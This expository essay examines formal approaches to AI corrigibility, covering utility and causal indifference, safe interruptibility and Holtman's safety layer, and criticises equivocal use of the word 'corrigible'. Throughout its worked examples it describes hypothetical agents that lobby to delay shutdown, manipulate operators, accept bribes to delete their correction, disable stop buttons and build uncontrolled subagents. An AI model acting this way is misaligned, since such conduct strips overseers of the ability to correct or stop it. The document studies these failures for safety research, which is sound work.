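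Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. With other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. For example, if the person errs 20% of the time and the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, it gets 3 on average by deferring. It would get 5 on average if it could find out the plan's value on its own, so it would no longer have a reason to defer to her.

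### Causal indifference

Another approach, causal indifference, changes how the agent reasons about the button. In the coin-toss example, the agent treats an unpressed button as evidence that the coin landed heads. Under causal indifference, the agent instead considers what would happen if something forced the button to stay up or forced it down.

Jessica Taylor examined this approach in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). She imagined an invisible mechanism that very rarely blocks the button and another that, equally rarely, presses it. The rest of the time, the button works normally. The agent's utility function counts only the rare cases, using U_N when the first mechanism blocks the button and U_S when the second presses it. If the two cases have equal weight, the agent maximises:

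½ E[U_N given do(no press)] + ½ E[U_S given do(press)]

The word "do" marks something that an outside force caused, rather than something the agent only observed. In these cases, nothing the agent does to the button makes a difference, so it has no reason to press the button or keep it from being pressed.

This removes the incentive to build the arm. When the mechanism blocks the button, the arm's push has no effect and the coin still lands heads half the time, so the expected normal utility is 5 with or without the arm.

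Causal indifference also solves the problem with the cranes. Software that halts them is worth ½ × 9.99 + ½ × 0 = 4.995, while software that ignores the button is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000,000) = −499,995. The agent therefore writes software that halts the cranes, and it services the emergency brakes for the same reason. But the size of the penalty now matters. If the penalty in U_S for cranes that kept moving were only 0.005, ignoring the button would be worth 4.9975, and the agent would again write software that ignores it.

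Carey and Everitt consider causal indifference an improvement because the agent prepares to follow a shutdown instruction and avoids building subagents that would ignore one. They also point out that it gives the agent no incentive to inform people properly. Telling the site manager about the oil leak would affect whether she tried to press the button, but the agent's utility function counts only cases in which her attempt makes no difference. The agent also has no reason to fix a loose wire behind the button, because in those cases the mechanisms would hold the button up or push it down anyway.

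In one example, neither utility indifference nor causal indifference makes a system corrigible. The system can earn a small reward by manipulating its operator, who would prefer it to shut down half the time. Once manipulated, the operator may not request shutdown even when it would be better. Systems with either kind of indifference manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction they receive. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down.

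Taylor's own two objections concern the rare cases. One is that the agent will make bad bets, because it acts as if whether the button goes down is unrelated to whether people try to press it. For example, a ticket that pays out only if people push the button and it stays up is almost worthless, but the agent would pay a good price for it because the button stays up in half of the cases it counts.

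The other objection is more serious. When the mechanism blocks the button, people who have tried to press it may turn to other methods, such as bombs. That would reduce U_N, so the agent has an incentive to stop them, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically beforehand. Taylor considered it brittle and unrealistic to tell people not to use bombs if the button fails. She thought both problems arose because the agent ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen, and she was unsure whether any form of utility indifference could avoid this.

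### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) instead studies how interruptions affect what an agent learns. In its example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody meant to teach it that.

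They prevent this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. When somebody presses the button, an override selects the robot's actions for a while, as if the robot had chosen them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any policy interruptible by adding such an override. Keeping the interruptions from distorting what the agent learns is harder.

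Formally, an agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy becomes as good in the long run as the best policy for an agent that will never be interrupted again. At first, the override must not work every time, because the agent still has to explore, but its probability of working must rise towards one.

Some common learning methods already have this property. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value by assuming it will take the best available action next, even if an override makes it do something else. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it keeps exploring enough. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the action it actually takes next, so interruptions affect its estimates and it isn't safely interruptible, though a simple change can make it so. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that the result for Q-learning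 depends on interruptions overriding the agent's action rather than forcing it to stay in the same state.

Safe interruptibility describes what a learner converges to, so it allows bad behaviour before then. A robot could spend its first month avoiding the person with the button and still be safely interruptible, as long as the effect of interruptions on its policy eventually disappeared. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has already given the robot a correct reward function, but corrigibility matters most when the reward function is wrong.

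Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an ideal learning agent, too powerful for any computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments. They present this result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility* (2017), replies that the method changes only what happens after an interruption has occurred. An AI that foresaw its first shutdown, and realised that it had to keep running to achieve its goal, could resist before it was ever interrupted. He adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it.

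The proof and the objection seem to concern different agents. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prevent interruptions, but the proof doesn't show that an agent which correctly predicts its own shutdown would act that way.

### The properties and the four informal conditions

The table compares the 2015 conditions for corrigibility with what each property gives an agent reason to do. It covers only shutdown, not changes to the agent's goals.

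| Property | Accepts shutdown | Doesn't manipulate or deceive | Repairs safety measures | Keeps subagents under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown indifference, produced by the correction term | Yes, as well as U_S describes it | No. It may lie when lying is free, or modify people who would press the button after good news | No, if repairs cost any normal value | No, if obedient subagents cost any normal value |
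| Causal indifference | Yes, if obeying is possible and the penalty for disobeying is large enough | No. It may manipulate people for a reward or to stop them resisting after the button fails | Partly. It maintains equipment for use after a press, but has no reason to fix the button | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Preference for deferring, as in the off-switch game | Yes, if the person errs rarely enough and the agent's beliefs are sound | Sometimes. It may distort what a person reports if it expects to work out the truth | It leaves the switch working under the same conditions as for shutdown | The game has no subagents |
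| Safe interruptibility | An override imposes the interruption, and the agent's policy eventually stops reflecting it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

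## When does one word with two meanings spoil an argument?

A shutdown-indifferent agent may lie to its programmers, let its emergency brakes rust and write crane software that ignores the button. Someone who calls this agent "corrigible" can still appear to show that people will be able to correct it:

1. This agent is "corrigible".
2. Corrigible agents let us fix our mistakes.
3. So this agent will let us fix our mistakes.

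Both premises look sound. The first can be a theorem if "corrigible" means shutdown indifference, and the second is close to a definition of the word in its ordinary sense.

A valid argument of this shape has three terms, and the middle one links the other two. For example, sparrows are birds and birds have feathers, so sparrows have feathers. The argument about the agent has four terms: the agent, shutdown indifference, corrigibility and letting us fix our mistakes. No premise connects shutdown indifference to corrigibility. Using one word in two senses where the argument needs one is called equivocation.

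Most equivocations are easy to spot. "This stamp is mint, and mint grows in gardens, so this stamp grows in gardens" is obviously a bad argument because the two meanings of "mint" are unrelated. A switch between the two meanings of "corrigible" is much easier to miss because they overlap and researchers designed one to stand in for the other.

A simple test is to replace the word with its definition each time it occurs, then see which steps survive.

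| Meaning in premise 1 | Meaning in premise 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Ordinary | Both premises can be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow |
| Formal | Formal | The conclusion follows, but premise 2 is false, because a shutdown-indifferent agent may remove a mechanism that would have shut it down |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | The conclusion follows, but nobody has proved premise 1 |

### The missing premise

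To repair the argument, its author has to add a bridging claim that an agent with the formal property will behave corrigibly in stated circumstances.

If the stamp collector's best plan that leaves the button alone has a higher normal value than any plan that interferes with the button, then by Theorem 4 the machine leaves the button alone. If people can also reach the button and change the machine's goal while it is off, and if U_S describes a safe way to shut down, they can fix their mistakes.

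The step that uses Theorem 4 is mathematics, but the suppositions are about a particular machine in a particular warehouse, so somebody has to check them. They fail if the machine can lie without penalty, or if it can build an arm to press the button after a bad gamble. They also fail if the machine doesn't maximise the utility function in the theorem, and no proof about that function can show whether it does.

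A bridging claim can be useful even if it covers very little. An engineer can check a claim about one warehouse by inspecting it, but the cranes are a counterexample to the general claim that shutdown-indifferent agents always behave corrigibly.

### The same test on other words

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, applied the substitution test to Michel Foucault's writing about truth. Foucault wrote that truth "is already power", but also that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition in a passage, striking claims about the politics of truth became ordinary remarks about how institutions produce statements.

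Shackel then numbered fourteen references to truth in another passage. By his count, eight had the redefined meaning, three had the plain meaning and three could have both. He was writing a polemic, and Foucault's admirers may dispute his labels, but anyone can label the uses of "corrigibility" in a paper the same way.

People can also equivocate in good faith. In 1945, the philosopher Carl Hempel observed that several plausible principles about how evidence "confirms" a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Rudolf Carnap, the paradox comes from mixing two senses of "confirms". Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if it leaves the hypothesis's probability above some threshold, and incrementally if it raises that probability.

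An example with a fair die shows how mixing the two meanings goes wrong. Suppose one person in ten is left-handed. Learning that a roll was even raises the probability of "the roll was even and the die's owner is left-handed" from 0.05 to 0.1, so the roll confirms that statement. Whatever confirms a statement also confirms anything that follows from it. The roll therefore confirms that the owner is left-handed, which is absurd.

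The first step holds only in the incremental sense, since 0.1 is below any sensible threshold. The second step holds in the absolute sense, because a statement's consequences are at least as probable as the statement itself. It fails in the incremental sense, because the chance that the owner is left-handed is 0.1 both before and after the roll. Carnap admitted that he had not properly separated the two senses in parts of his book on probability.

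### Motte and bailey

Shackel's paper also introduced the term "motte and bailey doctrine", after a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and dank. The bailey is the surrounding land, which is pleasant to live on but protected only by something like a ditch. The defenders retreat to the motte under heavy attack and return to the bailey once the attackers have gone. In philosophy, the bailey is the position someone wants to hold, and the motte is the one they can defend.

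In this case, the bailey is "we can make advanced AI accept correction" and the motte is "this model agent satisfies these equations". A researcher might claim the first in a talk, retreat to the second when someone asks a good question about subagents, and then repeat the first in a grant application without revising it.

In a 2014 post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel corrected people who had called this a fallacy. A fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions. Someone who believes both claims about AI hasn't yet argued for either. They commit a fallacy when they offer support for the motte as if it supported the bailey. Shackel gives the crudest form of this as "Motte, therefore Bailey".

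He adds that the shift between the two positions generally doesn't depend on a word changing meaning. For example, the argument "This model agent satisfies these equations, so we can make advanced AI accept correction" doesn't contain the word "corrigible", so replacing the word with its definition won't expose the gap. A reader has to compare what the author proved with what the author concluded.

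The popular version of the idea is looser. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) describes it as making a bold claim in a debate, retreating to an obvious one when challenged, and then returning to the bold one. One of its examples is people who defend their certainty about a "singularity" by saying the word only means a time when technology is unimaginably different, but who otherwise use it for a specific scenario in which machine intelligence explodes. In 2020, RealClearInvestigations applied the term to American political slogans. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner used it to warn Koen Holtman about calling an agent "corrigible" because it had a formal property.

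The motte-and-bailey comparison fits only partly here. Shackel defines the motte as a position its defenders don't really want, but many mathematicians do want the theorem. If an author claims only the theorem, there is no bailey, even if readers might hope for a stronger claim.

### How a claim grows

The researcher with the grant application may know that the theorem doesn't support the bold claim. Other authors switch meanings without noticing. Suppose an author defines "corrigible" as shutdown indifference on page 3 and proves her theorem on page 9. On page 20, she writes that because the agent is "corrigible", operators can start with a rough goal and improve it later. She hasn't retreated from anything, since nobody has challenged her. She would probably change the sentence if a colleague read it back to her with the definition in place of the word.

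A claim can also become stronger without anybody changing position. The person who first makes it adds caveats, and these gradually disappear as other people repeat the claim. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes an earlier post that calls this "hedge drift".

For example, an author proves that a model agent is shutdown indifferent, given a suitable U_S, and calls this property "corrigibility". A second paper reports that the author has constructed a "corrigible" agent. Someone who reads only the second paper concludes that researchers know how to build AI that accepts correction. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, even though the theorem still holds, the second paper used the author's own term, and the reader took the word in its ordinary sense.

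Shackel thinks it is unfair to call different statements by different people a fallacy, because there is no single argument to criticise. But he thinks critics can fault people who profess the same doctrine if some advance the bailey while others defend the motte. That criticism doesn't seem to apply to an author who has merely shortened a result to cite it.

The post on hedge drift puts more of the responsibility on whoever made the original claim. It argues that people should expect their caveats to vanish, and that failing to take simple precautions comes close to intellectual dishonesty. It also suggests that some people may want the caveats to vanish, since others then spread the bold version for them. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* argues that people who promote simple statements should make some effort to counter the problem, but that their critics should be lenient with them.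 For a theorem, one simple precaution is to put its main conditions in the abstract, since many readers read no further.

### Replacing a vague concept deliberately

Giving an old word a more exact meaning is legitimate. Carnap called this explication, which replaces an unclear concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) gives the example of "planet". When astronomers discovered Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, it was unclear whether they had found a tenth planet. They adopted an exact definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto.

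Carnap had four criteria for a good explicatum, all of them matters of degree:

- **Similarity:** people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept.
- **Exactness:** it has explicit rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people state general laws or prove theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

His example was replacing the sensation of "warmer" with temperature. Thermometers make temperature exact, and it appears in simple laws about gases. It is also similar to the old concept, because things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. That statement is a bridging claim, and anyone with a thermometer can test it.

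Shutdown indifference is exact and fairly simple, and Soares and colleagues proved several theorems with it, but it isn't similar enough to the ordinary idea of corrigibility. If an engineer says "we need a corrigible agent, so that it will tell us about loose wires", she can't replace "corrigible" with "shutdown-indifferent". The property does better as an explication of a narrower idea, that once an agent has taken its first action, it has no preference about whether a button is pressed. Carnap's method allows this, because the theorist first clarifies which use of a word she wants to capture. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend".

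Carnap also allowed large departures from the old concept where they were useful. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish. But what people knew about the old concept may not hold for the new one. "Whalers catch fish" stopped being correct when the classification changed. Similarly, "corrigible agents let us fix our mistakes" is true in the ordinary sense of "corrigible", but someone has to show separately that it is true of agents with the formal property.

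Pinder calls an explication partial if theorists introduce the new concept but keep using the old one. In a full explication, they drop the old concept from their theory, though they may still use it in everyday life, as physicists do with warmth. Work on corrigibility will probably remain partial, because researchers need the ordinary idea to explain what their equations are for and to notice where the equations fall short. As long as both concepts share a word, an argument may shift between them and commit the fallacy of four terms.

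The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication "change[s] the subject" instead of solving typical philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder thinks people have oversimplified this objection. Strawson's fuller argument is that everyday concepts serve many more purposes than scientific ones, and that philosophical puzzles come from the everyday concepts. If a bath feels warm to one person and cold to another, they may wonder whether it is really either, and they can't find out by reading a thermometer. To solve the puzzle, a philosopher has to find the mistake in their reasoning and explain why that reasoning seemed right.

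Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem that disappears once people state it exactly was never a real one. He may be right about the bath, but whether a machine will let us switch it off and repair its goal is a practical question, and more exact wording won't make it go away. Strawson's objection seems right when someone offers a proof of shutdown indifference as the answer to that question, though it doesn't count against the proof itself.

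Pinder also discusses Jonah Schupbach's distinction between explications that put fruitfulness first and those that put similarity first. A mathematician exploring what a utility function can do can reasonably put fruitfulness first, but an engineer who has to rely on the result needs similarity, at least wherever a difference from the ordinary idea could stop her from correcting the machine.

### Rejecting a theorem because of its name

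Critics can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a critic reads that an agent is "corrigible", finds that it lies and doesn't repair its button, and concludes that the proof must be wrong. Her argument also has four terms, because the author proved that the agent has a formal property, while she has shown that it lacks corrigibility in the ordinary sense. If each replaces "corrigible" with what they mean by it, they no longer disagree.

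A Slate Star Codex post calls a related mistake "weak-manning", attacking a real but unrepresentatively weak version of the other side's position. If an enthusiast has claimed that utility indifference solves corrigibility, a critic who refutes the enthusiast and then dismisses the theorems is weak-manning. The post warns that people who know both terms can easily end up accusing each other, one of weak-manning and the other of retreating to a motte. It advises dropping the disputed word and stating the actual claim.

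Shackel wrote that diagnosing a motte and bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal" to it, because such a doctrine survives only through its supporters moving back and forth between the two positions. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) gives this as an example of a strong claim complicated by obscurities in his account. The claim seems too strong if the motte is a theorem, since a valid proof doesn't depend on its supporters moving between positions.

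The theorems about shutdown indifference are useful even though the agent isn't corrigible. Theorem 4 shows that the agent won't give up albums to cover the button. The proof of Theorem 6 helps a designer see which part of the correction term to change so that the agent cares whether its cranes obey.

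## Did Holtman's 2019 paper prove that its agent is corrigible?

The 2015 correction term failed three of the five button desiderata. Holtman (2020) proposed a new correction in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* and claimed much more for it. The paper first appeared in 2019, and the second version, from April 2020, adds an important caveat.

In the paper's abstract, Holtman describes a corrigible agent as one that will not resist when authorised people try to change its goals and constraints. He claims to show how to build a safety layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", and to prove that the layer "works as intended in a large set of non-hostile universes". He warns that hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break safety features.

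In the body of the paper, Holtman often uses "corrigible" for an agent that meets six desiderata. Five are the button desiderata of 2015. The sixth is that the agent has an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the parts that let it act on the world) it will need for minimally successful shutdown behaviour.

### The car factory

Holtman tested his design in a simulated car factory. At each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. People prefer petrol cars at first, but they gradually discover the disadvantages, and at the end of step six they press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. Each petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, while each electric car always earns 1. The agent maximises its total reward over 25 steps, with later rewards counting for less.

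The agent can also build only nine petrol cars in a step and use the rest of its capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Its lobbying power is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press. At a power of 0.5, two lobbying actions delay the press by one step. The agent builds two fewer cars, which reduces its reward by 4. During the extra step it gets a reward of 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones, so its net gain is 6, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

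Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. At 1.5 or more, nobody ever presses the button. The agent does obey if somebody presses it, switching to electric cars at once.

Adjusting the rewards by hand works only if the numbers are exactly right. At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car is worth 2 after the press, because the factory then earns 20 per step either way. If the car is worth 1.5, the agent lobbies to delay the press, and if it is worth 2.5, the agent lobbies to bring it forward. The stamp collector's shutdown payoff also had to be exactly right.

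Holtman's correction, f_c, is a single extra reward that the agent receives when somebody presses the button:

f_c = expected reward from carrying on as normal − expected reward under the post-press reward function

Suppose ten steps remain, and ignore discounting. Continuing to make petrol cars would be worth 200 under the normal reward function, and switching to electric cars is worth 100 under the one that applies after the button is pressed. The correction is therefore 100, which brings the agent's total to 200, the same as it would have had without a press. With this correction, lobbying would only reduce the number of cars the agent makes. In the simulations, the corrected agent never lobbies at any of the lobbying powers shown, from 0.2 to 5.0.

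### What the new correction fixes

The 2015 correction is undefined when the agent is certain that the button will be pressed, as it is in the car factory. Holtman simulated a version of that correction with zero in place of the undefined value, and the agent went back to lobbying. His own correction starts both calculations from the world at the moment of the press instead of one step earlier, so the problem doesn't arise.

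This also reduces the incentive to manage the news. In Holtman's version of the coin toss, the agent can make a bet that produces 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses. After a loss, a mechanical arm that takes no resources to build presses the button. With the older correction, the agent bets even when its chance of winning is 0.3. With f_c, it decides only by the odds, so it refuses at 0.4 and bets at 0.6. But when it bets, it still builds a machine that may press its button, which Holtman counts as violating the desideratum against causing a press. He suggests making the arm take a lot of resources to build, in a world where the agent could make the same bet without it.

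Holtman's largest change was to make the agent's reward function part of the world, where the agent can rewrite it. Soares and colleagues had modelled the utility function as something outside the world that nothing could alter, so their agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman partly blames this modelling choice for their finding that the agent wouldn't preserve its shutdown behaviour.

Suppose the agent could change its post-press reward function so that it would keep building petrol cars after a press. With ten steps left, those cars are worth −200 under its present function. The correction stays at 100, because it depends on what an agent with the original function would earn. The total would fall from 200 to −100, so the agent does not change the function.

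Equipment doesn't get the same protection. If the electric-car machinery breaks, an agent with the original function would earn nothing either, so the correction rises from 100 to 200 and makes up the whole loss. In one simulation, the machinery will fail at step ten unless the agent gives up one petrol car at step three. With f_c alone, the agent keeps the car, and the factory stands idle after the failure.

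Holtman added the sixth desideratum because of this. To meet it, he adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward function for any situation in which an agent with the post-press function couldn't earn a minimum amount. The agent then gives up the car. Since the penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, it creates no new reason to lobby.

### What Holtman proved and what he argued

Holtman's exact proofs about behaviour cover two of the six desiderata. The agent acts exactly like one that has only the normal reward function, including the maintenance penalty, before a press, and like one that has only the post-press function afterwards. Holtman also proves that the agent has an incentive to protect the post-press function if there is any chance of a press. The other desiderata have a different kind of support.

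| Desideratum | Support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down after a press | Proof | The reward function survives, and the world responds in the same way whichever function the agent has |
| No incentive to prevent a press | Simulations and engineering measures | Interfering with the button costs resources, and the normal reward function doesn't favour it |
| No incentive to cause a press | Simulations and engineering measures | The same |
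| Builds only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands | Proof that the agent protects its post-press function, a simulation, and an argument about subagents | Advanced agents generally prefer subagents they can stop |
| Otherwise does its normal work | Proof | The same as for shutting down, with an exception for maintenance |
| Maintains what it needs for shutdown | Simulation of the penalty | Nothing in the world is working against it |

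The entry on subagents rests on an assumption. If the agent can build either of two equally expensive assembly lines for petrol cars, the maintenance penalty makes it choose the one it can stop. But the post-press function counts only complete cars. A subagent that went on making petrol engines forever wouldn't lower the reward, so nothing in the safety layer makes the agent give that subagent an off switch. Holtman expects an advanced agent to want subagents it can redirect, since it can't be sure what it will need them for later, and he assumes that this is enough.

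The condition about how the world responds is less obvious, and Holtman discovered why it mattered when he couldn't finish the proof without it. Suppose the agent builds a device that wrecks the electric-car machinery if it detects an agent with only the post-press function. The real agent has the combined function, so the device never goes off. But the device lowers the correction's deduction from 100 to 0, so the agent's total after a press rises from 200 to 300. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to get the extra 100 sooner. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage", and an appendix gives a revised correction that removes the incentive.

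The paper therefore doesn't contain a mathematical proof that the agent meets all six desiderata. Holtman concludes that the agent will meet them if his conditions hold, if the universe is friendly enough, and if the builders take some physical precautions.

### Bribes and buttons

The simulations show what can happen without those conditions. In one, a creature called the Bribal Cat appears just before step three and offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and from then on it lobbies to delay the button press. By accepting, the agent seems to lose mainly the cars it will later give up in order to lobby, and six free cars more than make up for that loss.

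A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the price to about 5,000 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty might spend huge sums protecting itself from meteorites. It would also pay a blackmailer two cars to call off an attack that probably wasn't coming. Another simulated pest, the Unstoppable Weasel, chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does. Holtman concludes that no design can be "corrigible" in every possible universe.

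The button itself is a more ordinary weakness. The agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it would reduce car production by 1% during that step, is indifferent if production would stay the same, and presses or disables it if production would rise by 1%. The stamp collector behaved the same way when tampering had a side benefit.

Holtman proposes making tampering hard. For example, a control centre could keep sending the agent permission to continue, signed with a secret key, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press of the stop button. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or attack the centre. This is a sensible precaution, but whether it works depends on the centre's locks and guards and on the encryption, none of which the theorem covers.

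### An agent that lobbies for other reasons

According to the caveat in the second version, an agent can provably satisfy all six desiderata and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". The example comes from *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), where people correct the agent by uploading a new reward function through an input terminal. When the function changes, the agent receives the value it expected under the old one minus the value it expects under the new one. In the original car factory, this again removes all lobbying.

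Holtman then lets the people attack the factory. If it keeps making petrol cars after they upload the new function, they conclude that something has broken and disable its petrol machinery. The attack would normally come after three steps of unwanted petrol production, though the agent can lobby for a delay. The attack never happens, because the agent switches to electric cars as soon as it receives the update. Yet at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, the agent lobbies people to delay the update.

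It does so because of how it calculates what its old goal would have been worth. It simulates a future, starting just after the update, in which it ignores the new function and keeps building petrol cars, and the people attack. If we ignore discounting and any lobbying against the attack, the simulated factory earns 20 per step for three steps and then 10 per step from electric cars. If the real update comes one step later, the agent gains a step worth 20 and loses one worth 10, which is the same gain that made the uncorrected agent lobby.

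At a lobbying power of 1.0 or more, the agent stops lobbying against the update, apparently because the simulated agent can hold off the attack with little effort. Holtman finds it encouraging that the layer works better for a more powerful agent, but the result comes from one toy world.

Taylor's objection to causal indifference was similar, with bombs in place of the attack on the factory.

Holtman proves that his agent acts the same way no matter who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. Signal indifference is a suitable name for this formal property. The agent would therefore lobby just as hard if somebody had cut the terminal's cable. It lobbies to postpone the moment when people start to expect electric cars, because in its simulation their disappointment leads to the attack.

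It is debatable whether this agent meets all six desiderata. One of them is that the agent has no incentive to prevent a button press, and Holtman writes in the earlier paper that the uncorrected agent fails it because it lobbies for a delay. The later agent meets it only if the desideratum covers incentives that come from the change of reward function but not those that come from people's reactions. That difference would probably not matter to someone the agent is lobbying.

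Like the stamp collector, the agent also plans as if no correction were coming. Given the chance at step six, it stops production and builds better petrol machinery, even though it knows that the update will follow immediately and that it will never use the machinery. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to civil servants who keep granting a solar subsidy until the day a new policy takes effect, even if they know the subsidy is failing. He points out that this blindness can help the people in charge keep control. But it falls short of the ordinary ideal of an agent that helps people correct it.

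### The argument about the word

In his 2021 survey of what "corrigibility" had come to mean, Holtman linked to the 2019 paper as an example of a design that provably met more of the 2015 desiderata. Yudkowsky commented that he hadn't yet looked at the paper but would be very surprised if it fulfilled the "very large claims" in its abstract. Alex Turner, who had read about six pages of the paper, agreed about the abstract.

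Turner thought Holtman wrote "an agent is corrigible" when he meant that it "satisfies a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior in certain situations". He added, "Be careful not to motte-and-bailey with English words!" In his own work, Turner wrote the name of a formal quantity in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday idea.

Holtman called this reading of his paper "broadly correct" and asked why anyone would expect anything else from a paper with such an abstract. He had used "corrigible" both informally and as shorthand for provably meeting the six desiderata. He regarded this as standard in mathematical writing, where writers rely on readers not to confuse the two uses. When he wrote the paper, he assumed that people in the field would connect the word with the 2015 list, and he learned only in late 2019 that they used it in many other ways.

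The substitution test mostly supports Turner. If "corrigibility" in the abstract means the six desiderata, the claim is roughly right, provided that the conditions hold and the arguments about buttons and subagents are sound. If it means the ordinary idea, the claim is wrong, because the agent may disable its button to make a few more cars. The abstract doesn't mention the desiderata and defines a corrigible agent as one that won't resist correction, so someone who reads only the abstract will naturally choose the ordinary meaning. Holtman said that "works as intended" was supposed to signal that he meant only specific formal properties, but the abstract uses ordinary words to describe what the layer is intended to do.

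Holtman's defence works better for the technical sections than for a section addressed to policy makers. One technical section is headed "Full corrigibility" and goes through the six desiderata in order, so few readers will be misled. In the section for policy makers, he writes that corrigible agents are "indifferent about how long society will take" to discover and correct unwanted behaviour. If "corrigible" means meeting the six desiderata, his own second factory is a counterexample, since he says an agent can meet them all and still lobby for a delay. A policy maker is also unlikely to have the technical definition in mind.

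Turner's comment passes the test because he said he was treating the paper as making claims about the intuitive idea. His objections count against that reading of the abstract, and he said he couldn't judge the paper's contributions without reading further. Yudkowsky's advice to look carefully before accepting the claims was reasonable, but he hadn't read the proofs, so his surprise isn't evidence about them.

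The motte-and-bailey charge seems too strong for the paper itself. Holtman stated a major condition in the abstract and spent much of the paper on cases where his design fails. In the abstract of the later paper, he avoids the problem by claiming only that the layer will "partially, and sometimes fully, suppress" the incentive to manipulate people.

### How strong a guarantee?

Turner and Holtman disagreed about more than the word "corrigibility". Holtman had written that his main contribution was to construct a "corrigibility safety layer" for utility-maximising agents and prove it correct. Turner quoted this and replied that, if it were true, he could apply the method to AIXI (an idealised learning agent that no real computer could run) with any utility function, and it would guarantee that AIXI did something useful without trying to stop people from deactivating it. He wrote that this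 would be "an absolute breakthrough".

Holtman replied that nobody could offer such a guarantee, because people are fallible, the universe may be hostile and agents see only part of the world. He thought Turner had picked up "utopian" expectations of what mathematics could do for safety from MIRI's work. He was offering a technique that would leave a low but non-zero risk of failure when wrapped around a well-tested system. He also pointed out that AIXI has to learn about its world and can make mistakes in prediction, which could make the layer less effective. The agent in his proofs can't make such mistakes, because it knows the physics of its universe perfectly.

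Turner answered that he had been judging the abstract. He paraphrased it as a claim that the layer "significantly increases the probability" that very advanced agents won't resist correction. Even this, he said, was a claim about how agents would behave after deployment, which a mathematical result does not normally establish. Holtman agreed that the paraphrase was what he had meant.

This is a significant concession. Holtman had already agreed that the paper was about a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations, and none of its theorems includes a probability that deployed agents will resist. To get from the formal property to a claim about that probability, he also needs to show that builders can make tampering difficult, keep the reward function intact and describe a safe way to stop. His arguments for this are reasonable, but they aren't part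 of the proof. They come from safety engineering, where people combine several imperfect layers of protection so that they are unlikely to all fail together.

Turner's standard was also higher than the abstract required. He wanted a guarantee for every environment, but Holtman had limited his claim to non-hostile universes. Still, the terms "arbitrarily advanced" and "superintelligent" can suggest the broader guarantee. The paper calls an agent "superintelligent" if it is "maximally adapted" to maximising utility in its universe. By that definition, the agent in the car factory is superintelligent because it can work out the best of a handful of actions. Turner preferred to say that Holtman had computed optimal policies in toy environments. Holtman admitted that he had chosen a provocative definition to make readers stop and think.

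### A rock on the button

Turner and Holtman's remaining disagreement was about whether anyone can locate the event "the button is pressed" in a learned world model, an agent's internal picture of how the world works. Turner said that researchers don't know how to robustly pick out things in such a model, and that anyone who assumes in a paper that they can should say so. Holtman called this "deeply misleading", because engineers routinely build systems that recognise simple signals such as a stop button.

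Turner then asked about a button that gives the agent only a 0 or a 1 at each step, and how AIXI would tell worlds where humans are pressing it from worlds where a rock has fallen on it. Holtman answered that his agent doesn't need to, because any press is supposed to stop it, whatever the cause. He didn't trust a machine-learning system to distinguish people from rocks in every possible emergency, so he preferred to accept that a falling rock might occasionally stop the factory.

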